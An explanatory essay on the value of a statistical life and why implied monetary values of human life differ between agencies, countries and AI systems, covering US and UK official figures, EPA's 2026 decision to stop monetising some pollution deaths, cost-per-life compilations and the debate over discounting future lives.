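# Inconsistent values of human life in AI systems built by different organisations

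## What a value of life measures

Governments, companies and health services regularly decide how much to spend on reducing the risk of death. A transport ministry weighs the price of a crash barrier against the deaths it would prevent, and a carmaker chooses how much safety equipment to fit. Each decision implies a rate of exchange between money and lives, and these rates differ widely between organisations and sometimes within one. An AI system that makes or advises on these decisions also relies on such a rate. A developer may have entered it as a number, or it may result, unnoticed, from a threshold, the training data or preferences the system has learned. Systems from different organisations can therefore put very different monetary values on removing the same risk of death.

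Whether that amounts to a fault depends a good deal on what the sums measure, and on what exactly is inconsistent with what.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists usually start from the value of a statistical life (VSL): the money people give up for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. The standard illustration appears in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* (EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency). Take 100,000 people, and suppose that some measure would lower each person's risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Across the group, that means one death fewer on average. If people would pay $100 each for the reduction, the group as a whole would pay

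100,000 × $100 = $10 million

to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. The size of the group drops out of the sum. Ten million people would pay $1 billion between them and prevent a hundred expected deaths, which is $10 million apiece again. "Expected" matters here. In one year the measure might prevent no death at all and in another year three, and nobody could say afterwards whose deaths they would have been.

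The VSL describes how people trade money against small risks. According to EPA, its rules typically reduce each person's risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. The VSL does not put a price on a particular person. Someone who pays $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death has not agreed to die for $10 million, and there is no reason to expect the same rate to hold when the risk is large or death is certain.

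The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term "value of statistical life" (VSL) in 1968. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) describes this as an attempt to avoid the moral question of what a life is worth by asking what a lower risk is worth to the people who bear it. The main alternative at the time was to count the earnings lost when someone dies, which gives a retired person or a homemaker almost no value. US agencies kept using such figures, a few hundred thousand dollars per death, until about 1980. In an interview with Merrefield, in *Q&A*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi recalled replacing them in the analysis of a proposed rule on hazardous workplace chemicals, which had failed its cost-benefit test. With a VSL of three to four million dollars, the benefits grew tenfold and the rule passed.

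A figure like $100 for a 1 in 100,000 risk comes mostly from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that are otherwise similar, and the difference measures how much extra money workers accept for the extra risk. In an example Viscusi gave to Marketplace (2019), 10,000 workers each receive an extra $1,000 for a risk that will kill one of them on average, so the value of a life is again $10 million. The other main source is surveys that ask people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk.

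Both methods have weaknesses. Workers may not know the risks they run, and they take jobs for many reasons besides pay and danger. Wage data also leave out retired people, although EPA's rules greatly affect the health of people aged 65 and over, according to Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*. Surveys can reach those people, but the questions are hypothetical, and many respondents struggle with a probability as small as 1 in 100,000.

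Estimates therefore vary widely. EPA (2024) derives its figure from 26 estimates, 21 based on wages and five on surveys, all published between 1974 and 1991. In 2022 dollars, they range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. The agency fits a statistical distribution to them and uses the mean of that distribution, $10.7 million; the standard deviation is $7.2 million. Some of the variation is probably measurement error, which EPA warns may be considerable in the wage estimates. Even so, two organisations could each choose a published study in good faith and get values that differ by a factor of more than twenty.

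### Life-years and quality of life

A second source of disagreement is the unit. Critics of counting lives point out that a life can only be extended, not saved permanently. *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health*, from the White House budget office (OMB), gives this as the reason analysts developed the life-year, which is one year of added life. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a life-year weighted by the person's health during that year, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two years at a weight of 0.5 make one QALY.

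Analysts can convert a VSL into a value per life-year. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) shows how the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) does this. HHS starts with a VSL of $14.1 million and assumes that it describes a 40-year-old, who has 40.7 years left on average. It then counts each year for about 3% less than the one before, which reduces the total to 23.1 years. Dividing $14.1 million by 23.1 gives roughly $611,000 per life-year. Discounting at 7% reduces the total to 13.7 years and raises the value to about $1.03 million. Weighting the years by health as well gives $726,000 per QALY at the 3% rate.

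The calculation assumes that a year of life has the same value at any age. The EPA does not recommend this method because it requires large assumptions, some of which empirical studies have contradicted.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Suppose a road improvement prevents deaths among people of about 40, at $6 million per death, and a hospital programme prevents deaths among patients who have two years left, at $4 million per death. Per life, the hospital programme is cheaper, and both cost far less than $14.1 million. Per life-year, the road improvement costs about $260,000 ($6 million divided by 23.1) and the hospital programme about $2 million, more than three times what HHS would pay. If the patients spend their two years in health with a weight of 0.5, the hospital programme costs $4 million per QALY. A ministry that counts lives would fund the hospital programme first, while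 one that counts life-years would refuse it, even if both started from the same VSL. Whether the old should count for less in this way is a separate dispute. Two organisations, or two AI systems, with the same VSL can still treat the same people differently.

### What a decision reveals

Many organisations never write down a value of life, and those that do may not follow it, but their decisions still imply one. The implied value of life is the cost per expected death prevented at which a decision rule switches from acting to not acting.

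An outsider can seldom see the switching point but can often work out the cost per life saved, which is the net cost of a measure divided by the deaths it prevents. Net cost subtracts any savings and, in OMB's practice, the value of other benefits such as fewer injuries. Some measures have a negative net cost, and adopting one of those reveals nothing about the value of life, because it would be worth doing even if lives counted for nothing. Where the net cost is positive, each decision puts a bound on the value the organisation places on a life. An organisation that adopts a measure at $5 million per life saved acts as if a life is worth at least $5 million, and one that rejects it acts as if a life is worth less than that.

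The values implied by such decisions are bounds. Banzhaf reports two calculations that Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot and a student of Schelling's, made in 1963 from decisions of the US Air Force. The first used the manual's instructions on when pilots should eject from a failing aircraft and when they should try to land it. Ejecting saved some pilots but lost more aircraft, and the instructions implied that a pilot's life was worth at least $270,000. The second used the decision to build an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber, with a design cost that the Air Force first put at $80 million. Carlson expected the capsule to save one to three lives a year, which implied a minimum value of between $1.17 million and $9 million per life, depending on the assumptions. The two results are consistent because both are minimums, and a single value of, say, $10 million fits both. A contradiction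 would have required the Air Force to reject a safety measure as well. For example, turning down a device that cost $500,000 per pilot saved would have implied a value below $500,000, which conflicts with the capsule's minimum of at least $1.17 million.

Even a genuine bound holds only if the organisation based its decision on the deaths at stake. Carlson thought the capsule might be valuable partly for the message it sent to air crews. If so, the calculation counts some money the Air Force spent on morale as money spent on saving pilots' lives. A bound can also be too low, since an organisation may reject a cheap measure simply because this year's budget has run out or nobody showed it the estimate.

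Most real choices are between degrees of safety, and for these a programme's average cost per life saved can mislead badly. A review in The New York Review of Books gives the hypothetical example of limits on arsenic in drinking water. A stricter limit would prevent 30 deaths a year for $200 million, and a much stricter one would prevent 40 for $600 million. The much stricter limit costs an average of $15 million per life saved, but the additional ten lives cost $400 million, or $40 million each.

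| Choice | Deaths prevented a year | Average cost per life | Cost of each further life | Implied value of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current limit | 0 | – | – | below $6.7 million |
| Stricter limit | 30 | $6.7 million | $6.7 million | $6.7 million to $40 million |
| Much stricter limit | 40 | $15 million | $40 million | at least $40 million |

A regulator with a VSL of $20 million who looked only at averages would approve the much stricter limit, because the average cost per life saved is $15 million. It would then pay twice its VSL for each of the last ten lives. The cost of the last life saved, which economists call the marginal cost, shows how much a decision-maker is willing to pay to save a life.

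The gap between the two can be very large. Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, studied EPA's decision to ban asbestos in some products and not in others, which a court later overturned. They used estimates of cost and of cancer cases avoided for 31 products, and treated each case avoided as a life saved. For the 21 products that were banned, these estimates add up to about $530 million and some 200 cases, an average of $2.6 million per case. But two thirds of the avoided cases came from one type of brake lining, at $100,000 each, while the ban on parts for automatic transmissions cost the most, at $500 million per case.

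Neither the average nor the extreme shows where EPA drew its line. To estimate that, Van Houtven and Cropper fitted a statistical model in which a ban becomes more likely as the number of cases avoided rises and less likely as the cost rises. In simplified form, the model predicts a ban when

*a* × (cases avoided) − *b* × (cost) > 0,

so the switching point is a cost per case of *a*/*b*. It came to about $49 million in 1989 dollars, with a 95% confidence interval from $37 million to $61 million. That is nearly twenty times the average cost.

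### Three meanings of inconsistency

People use the word "inconsistent" for at least three different situations, and it helps to keep them apart.

US guidance allows official values of life to differ. HHS uses $14.1 million and EPA $10.7 million, although part of the gap is inflation because the figures are in different years' dollars. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the budget office's 2003 instructions to agencies mention academic estimates from $1 million to $10 million but don't recommend a particular one.

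The values implied by decisions may also differ, whether or not the official figures do. Van Houtven and Cropper's shorter account for Resources for the Future, *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, gives an implied value of about $52 million per cancer case among people who apply pesticides, but about $15 million in most of EPA's decisions on toxic air pollutants.

And a single decision-maker may contradict itself. EPA banned asbestos-cement shingles at $77 million per case and left asbestos packing on the market at $43 million. If nothing but cost and cancer mattered, no value of life fits both decisions: the ban requires at least $77 million, and the refusal to ban requires less than $43 million. (The model allows for other influences, such as politics, so this may be a contradiction only on paper.)

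Two organisations can have different official or implied values of life without either contradicting itself. Suppose one agency values a life at $5 million and another at $10 million, and each applies its figure without exception. The first will reject a measure that costs $7 million per life saved, and the second will adopt it. This disagreement is an inconsistency between actors. Inconsistency within an actor means that one organisation or system applies different values to risks it has no reason to treat differently.

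Whether different values of life are inconsistent depends on whether there is a reason for the difference, and on who counts as one actor. EPA's low figure for air pollutants is an example. In 1987 a court ruled that the agency could consider costs only after it had brought the risk down to an acceptable level. After that, EPA regulated every source that exposed the worst-affected person to a cancer risk above 1 in 10,000, whatever the cost, and kept to roughly $15 million per case below that line. The agency was following the law as the court read it, though someone who looked only at the spending would think it held both a finite and an unlimited value of life.

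AI systems make it harder to say who counts as one actor, because one model can make decisions for many principals, meaning the people, firms or public bodies it acts for. If a hospital and a carmaker give the same model different values of life, its answers will differ because of their choices. The model itself is inconsistent if it trades money against lives at different rates for the same hospital and the same risk because someone reworded the question.

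## The figures governments use

Official values of life are stated in different years' dollars, so even one department's figures need care when compared. The US health department, HHS, used $13.6 million in early 2025 and $14.1 million a year later. The first figure, from Kearsley (2025), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025*, is in 2024 dollars and applies to deaths prevented in 2025. The second is in 2025 dollars and applies to deaths prevented in 2026. Inflation and a year's growth in earnings account for the whole rise.

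A fair comparison needs a common base year, meaning the year whose prices and incomes a figure reflects. For 2025, the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million on a page that the department keeps up to date, and Kearsley gives $14.0 million for HHS. EPA tells its analysts to start from $7.4 million in 2006 dollars and bring it up to the year of the analysis. Consumer prices rose by about 60% between 2006 and 2025, so the 2025 equivalent is about $11.8 million. (The "roughly $11.7 million" in The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* has no base year, but is presumably the same figure.)

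| Base year | Transport | Health | Environment, adjusted for inflation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $6.0 million | no department-wide figure | $7.9 million |
| 2013 | $9.2 million | $9.0 million | $8.6 million |
| 2024 | $13.7 million | $13.4 million | $11.5 million |
| 2025 | $14.2 million | $14.0 million | $11.8 million |

The transport and health departments' figures now differ by between 1% and 2%. EPA's figure was almost a third above transport's in 2009, but by 2025 transport's was a fifth above EPA's. Much of the present gap with EPA comes from how the agencies update their figures. Transport and health raise theirs for growth in real incomes as well as for inflation, reasoning that richer people will pay more for safety. If transport had adjusted its 2013 figure for inflation alone, the figure would now be about $12.7 million, and more than half of the gap would disappear. An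 EPA analysis that allowed for income growth would also produce a figure above $11.8 million.

All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in HHS's own figures for 2025, which run from a low estimate of $6.5 million to a high estimate of $21.3 million.

### How the American figures drew together

The spread was much wider in the 1980s. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (Gillette and Hopkins 1988), which drew on officials' accounts of their agencies' practices, reports that EPA staff had used values from $400,000 to $7 million per life. EPA's first written guidance, from 1983, pointed to the same range. Some of the values had little basis. At a 1985 congressional hearing on asbestos, an EPA official called the agency's $1 million per life "in essence an arbitrary figure" that served as a baseline.

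The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no explicit value of life. It valued avoiding one person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed, at $1,000. The implied value per death therefore depended on how much radiation was estimated to cause one, and would have changed if that estimate were revised, even with the $1,000 left the same. Gillette and Hopkins cite a calculation of $7.4 million, which implies one death for every 7,400 person-rem. An earlier report for the commission gave a range of $4 million to $100 million, depending on the assumptions.

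Gillette and Hopkins nevertheless thought that the explicit figures were converging on $1 million to $2 million. The Department of Transportation's figure was in that range in 1990, at $1.5 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department raised it to $2.5 million in 1993 and, with inflation, to $3.0 million in 2002. In 2008 the department decided that this was "seriously out of date", citing newer research and the practice of other agencies. It averaged five studies, whose estimates ranged from $2.6 million to $8.5 million, and nearly doubled its figure to $5.8 million.

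The economist Viscusi told Merrefield why the transport department was slow to raise its value of life. The department had started from the low sums that courts award for wrongful deaths, and car industry representatives argued that a million dollars was plenty. Other agencies had an incentive to move faster, because a higher value of life made their own rules look better. The agencies did move towards better research, but the change also suited many of them, which is a reason to be a little careful about crediting the convergence to evidence alone.

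It also helped that agencies borrowed from one another. In 2010 HHS still had no department-wide policy, and its Food and Drug Administration tended to follow EPA. The Department of Homeland Security at first used the Department of Transportation's figures, partly because some of its agencies had come from that department. It later commissioned a report that recommended $6.3 million in 2008 dollars and suggested testing twice that amount for deaths from terrorism, since people may be willing to pay more to avoid them. The Department of Transportation overhauled its guidance in 2013 and HHS issued department-wide guidelines in 2016. Both have since raised their figures as prices and incomes have risen.

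The remaining gap in 2009 could affect a rule. In January 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration, part of the transport department, required automatic braking systems on certain lines. Using $6 million per life, it valued the prevention of deaths over 20 years at $175 million to $269 million. At EPA's $7.9 million, preventing the same deaths would have been worth about $230 million to $354 million.

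Offices within EPA used different figures for a time. From 2004, the air office used about $7 million per life (in 2008 dollars) in most of its rules, down from almost $8 million. The water office used $9 million in a 2005 rule and $8.5 million in a 2006 rule. The air office based its lower figure on newer reviews of the research, taking the midpoint between the 25th percentile of the estimates in one review and the 75th percentile in another. A co-author of one of the reviews objected that this formula had no scientific basis. EPA had not put the figure through peer review, and it eventually returned to a single value for all its offices.

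This was a fairly clear inconsistency within a single actor, since nobody had argued that a death from dirty air matters less than one from dirty water. EPA did make a similar argument about age. In its 2003 analysis of an air pollution plan, it tested valuing older people's lives at $2.3 million and younger people's at $3.7 million, which cut the plan's estimated benefits by more than $13 billion a year. Critics called this the "senior death discount". The agency dropped it, and Congress barred agencies from spending money on analyses that used such adjustments.

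### EPA stops valuing some deaths

In January 2026 EPA kept its value of a statistical life but stopped applying it to deaths from ozone and fine particles (PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across). Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, note that the deaths avoided by reducing these two pollutants have made up most of the benefits of all federal regulation for several decades.

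The change came with a rule on gas turbines, which are used in power plants, pipelines and data centres. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) gives uncertainty as the reason for the change. EPA says its past analyses gave the public a false sense of precision. They often relied on a national average benefit for each ton of pollution avoided, although a ton does far more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. EPA also doubts the estimates for places where the air already meets the national standards, and it lists the valuation of deaths among the uncertain steps. It will keep estimating emissions in tons, and will return to dollar values once it has enough confidence in the modelling.

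The lawyer Jeff Holmstead told The New York Times that the change could address a long-standing criticism from business groups that the government gave too much weight to the benefits of reducing particles when it set limits on other pollutants, such as mercury (summarised in Bracewell, 2026). A mercury limit might pass its cost-benefit test almost entirely because the same equipment also caught particles. Hubbell and Krupnick reject the distinction between intended and incidental benefits, on the grounds that an avoided death is a benefit whichever pollutant the rule targets.

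They also answer the argument from uncertainty. EPA's own software produces ranges as well as central estimates, and expert panels have reviewed its methods many times. Costs are uncertain too, partly because firms often find cheaper ways to comply than anyone predicted. Yet EPA wrote only a few lines about this uncertainty and kept publishing dollar figures for costs.

Critics charge that EPA now values these lives at nothing, as Viscusi told Merrefield. Ellickson (2026) argues more cautiously in *EPA Cuts People Out of the Picture*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, that a benefit an agency leaves unquantified is very likely to count as zero in practice. EPA disagrees, and told Planet Detroit that declining to put a dollar figure on health effects is different from giving them no weight.

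EPA is right that the two are different in principle. An official can look at a blank in the benefits column and still decide that the lives are worth the cost. But the arithmetic of the comparison has no room for a blank. The sum is

net benefit = (value of a life × deaths prevented) + other benefits − costs,

and leaving out the first term gives the same total as setting the value of a life to zero. Suppose that a rule costs $100 million, is expected to prevent 20 deaths and has no other benefits. At $11.8 million per life, the net benefit is $136 million. An analyst who doubts the evidence might halve the value of the benefits, and the rule would still come out $18 million ahead. With the deaths left out, it shows a loss of $100 million, and repealing it would show a gain of the same size. The omission therefore has a far larger effect than even a severe allowance for uncertainty, and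 it always favours the weaker rule. Software that adds up the dollar columns, whether a spreadsheet or an AI system, will not supply the missing judgement unless someone tells it to.

EPA could have reported deaths without pricing them. White House guidance recommends a break-even analysis for benefits that are hard to value, which calculates how large the benefits must be to cover the costs. In the example, anyone who valued a life at $5 million or more could see that the rule was worthwhile. But the turbine analysis estimates tons of pollution and not deaths, so a reader can't do this calculation or work out what value of life the decision implies.

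The dollar figures for the turbine rule leave out its effect on pollution. The rule tightens the limits for some turbines, at a cost of $19.4 million, and loosens them for a class of large, efficient ones, which saves between $53.2 million and $106.4 million, mostly in fuel. The net saving (at a 3% discount rate) is $33.8 million if operators build two of the efficient turbines every five years and $87.0 million if they build four. EPA's yearly estimates to 2032 add up to a fall of about 765 tons in nitrogen oxide emissions with two turbines and a rise of about 220 tons with four, so pollution increases in the case with the larger saving. The figures also cover different periods, since the fuel savings run over a turbine's 30-year life and the emission estimates stop in 2032.

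With so few tons at stake, the final rule might well show a net gain even with the health effects included. The version EPA proposed in 2024 is a stronger example. Utility Dive reports that the agency expected it to cost $166 million and bring net benefits of up to $340 million, partly through better health. Ellickson calls the final rule 90% less stringent and blames the one-sided accounting. That link is hard to prove, because the law requires EPA to base these standards on the best adequately demonstrated technology, taking cost into account, and a cost-benefit total doesn't determine the result. But the omission certainly removed the figures that would have shown the public what it was giving up.

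It also left EPA treating the same risk in two ways. Its general guidance still recommends using a single value of life in every analysis that quantifies a reduction in deaths, regardless of who is affected. A death from a toxic chemical in drinking water can still count for about $11.8 million, while a death from fine particles is left out of the calculation. If EPA doubts how many deaths the particles cause, the disagreement is over evidence, and the value of a life is the same in both cases. But scientific reviews have repeatedly found that fine particles cause early deaths, and nobody's best estimate of the number is zero.

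### The rest of 2026

In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* reported that six environmental and health groups had asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the turbine rule, and that the oil and gas industry was also challenging it. In a filing, the Environmental Defense Fund argues that failing to quantify the health benefits was unlawful and arbitrary.

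In June, three judges of the same court unanimously refused EPA's request to strike down the tighter limit on soot that the agency itself had adopted in 2024 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). EPA had argued, among other things, that its previous leaders wrongly ignored the cost to business. The limit stands for now, but the decision did not settle whether EPA may leave deaths out of its calculations. EPA estimated in 2024 that the limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032.

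One-sided totals also appeared outside the turbine rule. In February EPA ended its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks and announced savings of more than $1.3 trillion. *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (McDonald 2026) found that the figure included none of the standards' benefits, and that by one of EPA's own calculations the repeal could cost billions. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing standards for light vehicles and power plants would do about $780 billion of harm to air quality and health, in addition to the climate damage. Such estimates depend heavily on the value of a life they use, which is a good reason to publish that value.

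### Britain's three figures

In Britain the widest gap is between the health service and the rest of the government. NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should offer, for many years treated £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as the normal limit. In December 2025 the government announced a rise to between £25,000 and £35,000, as part of an agreement with the United States on medicines. The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. The Department for Transport values preventing a death at roughly £2 million, also in prices of around 2020.

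Converting these figures to one unit requires an assumption about how many QALYs a prevented death saves. This section uses the HHS numbers for a 40-year-old, which are 33.6 QALYs without discounting or 19.5 at a 3% discount rate, although they describe Americans. Dividing Transport's £2 million by these numbers gives about £60,000 or £103,000 per QALY. Multiplying the other two figures by the same numbers gives values per death.

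| | Official figure | Per death, no discounting | Per death, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, new range | £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY | £840,000 to £1.18 million | £490,000 to £680,000 |
| Treasury | £70,000 per QALY | £2.35 million | £1.37 million |
| Transport | about £2 million per death | about £2 million | about £2 million |

The Treasury and transport figures are compatible, since £2 million lies between the two Treasury results. The Treasury discounts health at 1.5% a year, which falls between the rates in the two columns. The health service pays much less. Transport's figure is 1.7 to 2.9 times the top of NICE's new range and 2.4 to 4.1 times the bottom. The true gap is somewhat larger because prices have risen since 2020, and it was larger still before NICE raised its range.

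The figures serve different purposes, however. The Treasury and transport values are meant to reflect what people would pay for safety or health. NICE's range is closer to a spending rule, because the health service has a limited budget and a costly new drug takes money away from other patients. A low threshold may therefore reflect the size of the budget more than the worth of a patient. The effect is still much the same for someone whose life depends on the money, and a government that wanted to save the most lives would have to ask why it pays more to save a life on the roads than in hospitals.

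### Richer and poorer countries

If richer people pay more for safety, official values should rise with national income. Analysts who lack local studies often take a value from one country and scale it:

*V*<sub>B</sub> = *V*<sub>A</sub> × (*Y*<sub>B</sub> / *Y*<sub>A</sub>)<sup>*e*</sup>

Here *V* is the VSL, *Y* is average income, and *e* is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. HHS assumes an elasticity of 1.0 when it updates its own figure, so the VSL rises by the same percentage as American earnings.

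The same assumption gives very low values for poor countries when applied across borders. Average income in India is about an eighth of the American level after allowing for lower prices, which reduces the HHS figure of $14.0 million to about $1.75 million. At market exchange rates, Indian incomes are closer to one thirty-second of American ones, and the value is about $440,000. If the elasticity is 1.5, because people who struggle to pay for food have little left for safety, an income of one eighth gives about $620,000. None of these is an official Indian figure, but they show how far apart three analysts could end up when they start from the same value and study the same country.

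Income also explains only part of the difference between countries. Britain's average income is roughly two thirds of America's, so the formula with an elasticity of 1.0 would predict a British VSL of about two thirds of the American one. In 2020 the US transport department used $11.6 million, while its British counterpart used £2 million, then worth about $2.6 million, or less than a quarter as much. Most of that gap must come from something other than income. Method is a likely cause, since the British figure goes back to surveys from the 1990s, whereas American agencies have relied mainly on wages.

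## What past safety decisions imply about the value of a life

American agencies now use official values of life that are within about a fifth of one another, but the costs per life saved that they have accepted differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Part of that difference comes from how analysts did the calculations, and part of it disappears when a cost per life saved is not treated as a value of life.

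### Three compilations

Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, collected 35 studies of American health, safety and environmental programmes. They drew 57 pairs of policies from these studies, usually the status quo and an alternative, and calculated the additional cost per additional life saved for each pair. They subtracted any other benefits the studies had expressed in dollars, such as injuries avoided, but did not correct for the studies' omissions. In 13 of the 57 pairs, the other benefits covered the whole cost. At the other extreme, tightening a workplace limit on acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, from 1 part per million to 0.2 would have cost $169 million per life saved.

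The median cost per life saved was $64,000 for the highway safety agency and $102,000 for the health department, but $2.6 million for EPA and $12.1 million for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). All seven OSHA cases concerned toxic substances. Measuring cost per life-year instead hardly changed the ranking but widened the gap, because road accident victims lost 41 years of life on average and cancer victims 16. The median OSHA measure cost more than 400 times as much per life-year as the median highway measure.

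Graham and Vaupel also asked how often the choice of a value of life would have changed the decision on a policy. Plausible values at the time ranged from $170,000 to $3 million, and only 11 of the 57 costs fell within that range. For the other 46, any value in the range would have led to the same decision. If that pattern is typical, the modest differences between today's official figures matter less than one might expect. But this applies only to choices between two options. When a regulator can choose how strict to make a limit, a higher value of life always favours a stricter one.

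In 1986 Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, carried out a similar exercise for federal rules. *A Review of the Record* covered 26 final rules, ten proposed ones and eight that agencies had rejected. In its table, the cost per life saved ranges from $100,000 (in 1984 dollars) for collapsible steering columns to $72 billion for a proposed workplace limit on formaldehyde. The most expensive final rule, a ban on a growth hormone in cattle feed, cost $132 million per life saved.

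Overall, EPA's final rules cost about 40 times as much per life saved as the transport agencies' rules, and OSHA's cost 83 times as much, but costs varied even more within EPA and OSHA. EPA's final rules ranged from $300,000 per life saved, for limits on chloroform and related chemicals in drinking water, to $53 million, for waste at active uranium mills. OSHA's ranged from $500,000 to $92.5 million. The clearest divide was between safety rules, which address accidents, and cancer rules. The median safety rule cost $500,000 per life saved and the median cancer rule $37.6 million, and OSHA's most expensive safety rule cost less per life saved than its cheapest cancer rule. Morrall attributed much of this difference to the law, because safety statutes tend to require what is reasonable or practicable, while many health statutes require nearly absolute protection.

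The largest compilation, *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), gathers published cost-effectiveness estimates for 587 measures, including many outside regulation, such as medical treatments. Where they could, Tengs and colleagues revised the estimates to show net cost per life-year saved. The median was $42,000 across all measures, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury reduction and $2.8 million for toxin control.

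| Compilation | Unit | Median, accident prevention | Median, toxic substances | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and Vaupel | life | $64,000 (highway agency) | $12.1 million (OSHA) | 190 |
| Morrall | life | $500,000 | $37.6 million | 75 |
| Tengs and colleagues | life-year | $48,000 | $2.8 million | 58 |

### One measure, several estimates

Some of the spread in these lists comes from analysts disagreeing about what the same measure would cost or how many people it would save, so it is not evidence of how anyone values life. Graham and Vaupel's table contains seven estimates of the cost of requiring air bags in cars, ranging from nothing to $408,000 per life. Its estimates for the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour range from nothing to $1.2 million. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found similar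 gaps in the list by Tengs and colleagues, where a ban on one type of foam insulation appears at both $11,000 and $220,000 per life-year, and arsenic controls at glass plants appear at both $2.3 million and $51 million.

Adjusting figures to make them comparable can also change them a lot. Morrall counted 50 avoided hospital stays, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as one life saved. In 12 cases he replaced the risk estimate with one from a published study that he thought closer to scientific opinion. For safety rules he often cut the assumed effectiveness from 100% to about 50%. He mostly left the agencies' cost estimates alone. He made the corrections because he thought agencies tend to exaggerate how well their rules work. That is plausible, but the corrections mostly lowered the number of lives saved and so raised the cost per life.

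Morrall also discounted costs and benefits by 10% for every year of delay, and for cancer this probably mattered more than his other choices. OSHA's 1978 acrylonitrile limit of 2 parts per million cost $3.5 million per life saved in Graham and Vaupel's table and $37.6 million in Morrall's. Inflation explains a factor of about 1.6. Discounting at 10% would produce the remaining factor of nearly seven if the cancers came 20 years after exposure, although a lower estimate of the risk could have had the same effect.

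### The dispute over discounting

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling examined Morrall's table rule by rule in a 1998 article, *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions*. Donohue's critical reply, *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, summarises the effect of her corrections. By Morrall's estimates, 22 of the 44 rules cost far more per life than workers demand for bearing a comparable risk. Heinzerling questioned whether the 44 rules were representative. She showed that Morrall's estimates were consistently less favourable than the agencies' and that several of the worst rules had been withdrawn or never adopted. These corrections reduced the number of rules with such high costs from 22 to 11, and the number fell to two when she also stopped discounting future lives.

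Discounting gives a death prevented in *t* years a weight of

1 / (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>,

where *r* is the yearly discount rate. If the money is spent now, the cost per life saved rises by the inverse of that weight. Suppose that a factory can remove a carcinogen this year at a cost of $3 million for each cancer death it prevents, and that the deaths would have occurred 30 years from now.

| Discount rate | Weight of a death in 30 years | Cost per life saved |
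|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | $3.0 million |
| 3% | 0.41 | $7.3 million |
| 5% | 0.23 | $13.0 million |
| 7% | 0.13 | $22.8 million |
| 10% | 0.06 | $52.3 million |

With a VSL of $10 million, the factory should remove the carcinogen if the discount rate is 3% and leave it in place if the rate is 5%. A crash barrier that prevents a death this year for $3 million has the same cost per life whatever the discount rate. So a list compiled with a 10% rate will make cancer prevention look much more expensive than road safety, even if the two cost the same per person saved.

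The main argument for discounting future lives is that not doing so leads to odd results. Morrall pointed out that without discounting, a rule that saves 100 lives in ten years would be better than an equally costly rule that saves 99 lives now, and any rule with permanent benefits would justify any immediate cost. OMB adds that if analysts discount lives at a lower rate than money, it always makes sense to put off a worthwhile rule. The $3 million in the example would grow to $7.3 million in 30 years at 3% interest, and could then save more people. But the same reasoning would apply again in 30 years, so nobody would ever spend the money.

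Heinzerling calls this argument specious. Saving a life may cost more in the future, and nobody can later prevent an exposure that has already happened. Someone who dies of cancer in 30 years also loses a whole life, whereas at a 5% discount rate that death counts as less than a quarter of a life. She also argues that there is little to discount in these cases, because the exposure happens at about the time the money is spent.

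By the definition of the VSL, the benefit to a worker whose exposure ends today is what the worker would pay now for a smaller risk of dying in 30 years. Most people would presumably pay less for that than for an equal cut in this year's risk. This supports some discounting, but it gives no reason to think that the right rate is 10%. Donohue, who thinks a rate of zero is plainly wrong, says that Heinzerling's article would have been a major contribution if she had argued only for a lower positive rate. Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (1996), in *Is There a Role for Benefit-Cost Analysis in Environmental, Health, and Safety Regulation?*, recommend a range of rates based on how people trade consumption now against consumption later.

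Viscusi (2007), in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, gives the example of a 3% discount rate, which counts a death in 20 years as 0.55 of a death today and a death in a century as 0.05. He also argues that low rates do not always favour the environment. The federal agency that built dams in the American West liked rates of around 2.5% because they made dams look worthwhile.

Some agencies partly offset discounting by first raising the value of a future life in line with expected income growth. *Tinkering With the Machinery of Life* cites the Department of Transportation, which raised its value from $6.2 million to almost $6.5 million for a life saved five years later. The value grew by about 0.9% a year, so a 3% discount rate has the effect of a rate of about 2%. The factory's cost per life would then be about $5.6 million. Discount rates near 2% would put the number of bad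 rules in Morrall's table between Heinzerling's two and her eleven.

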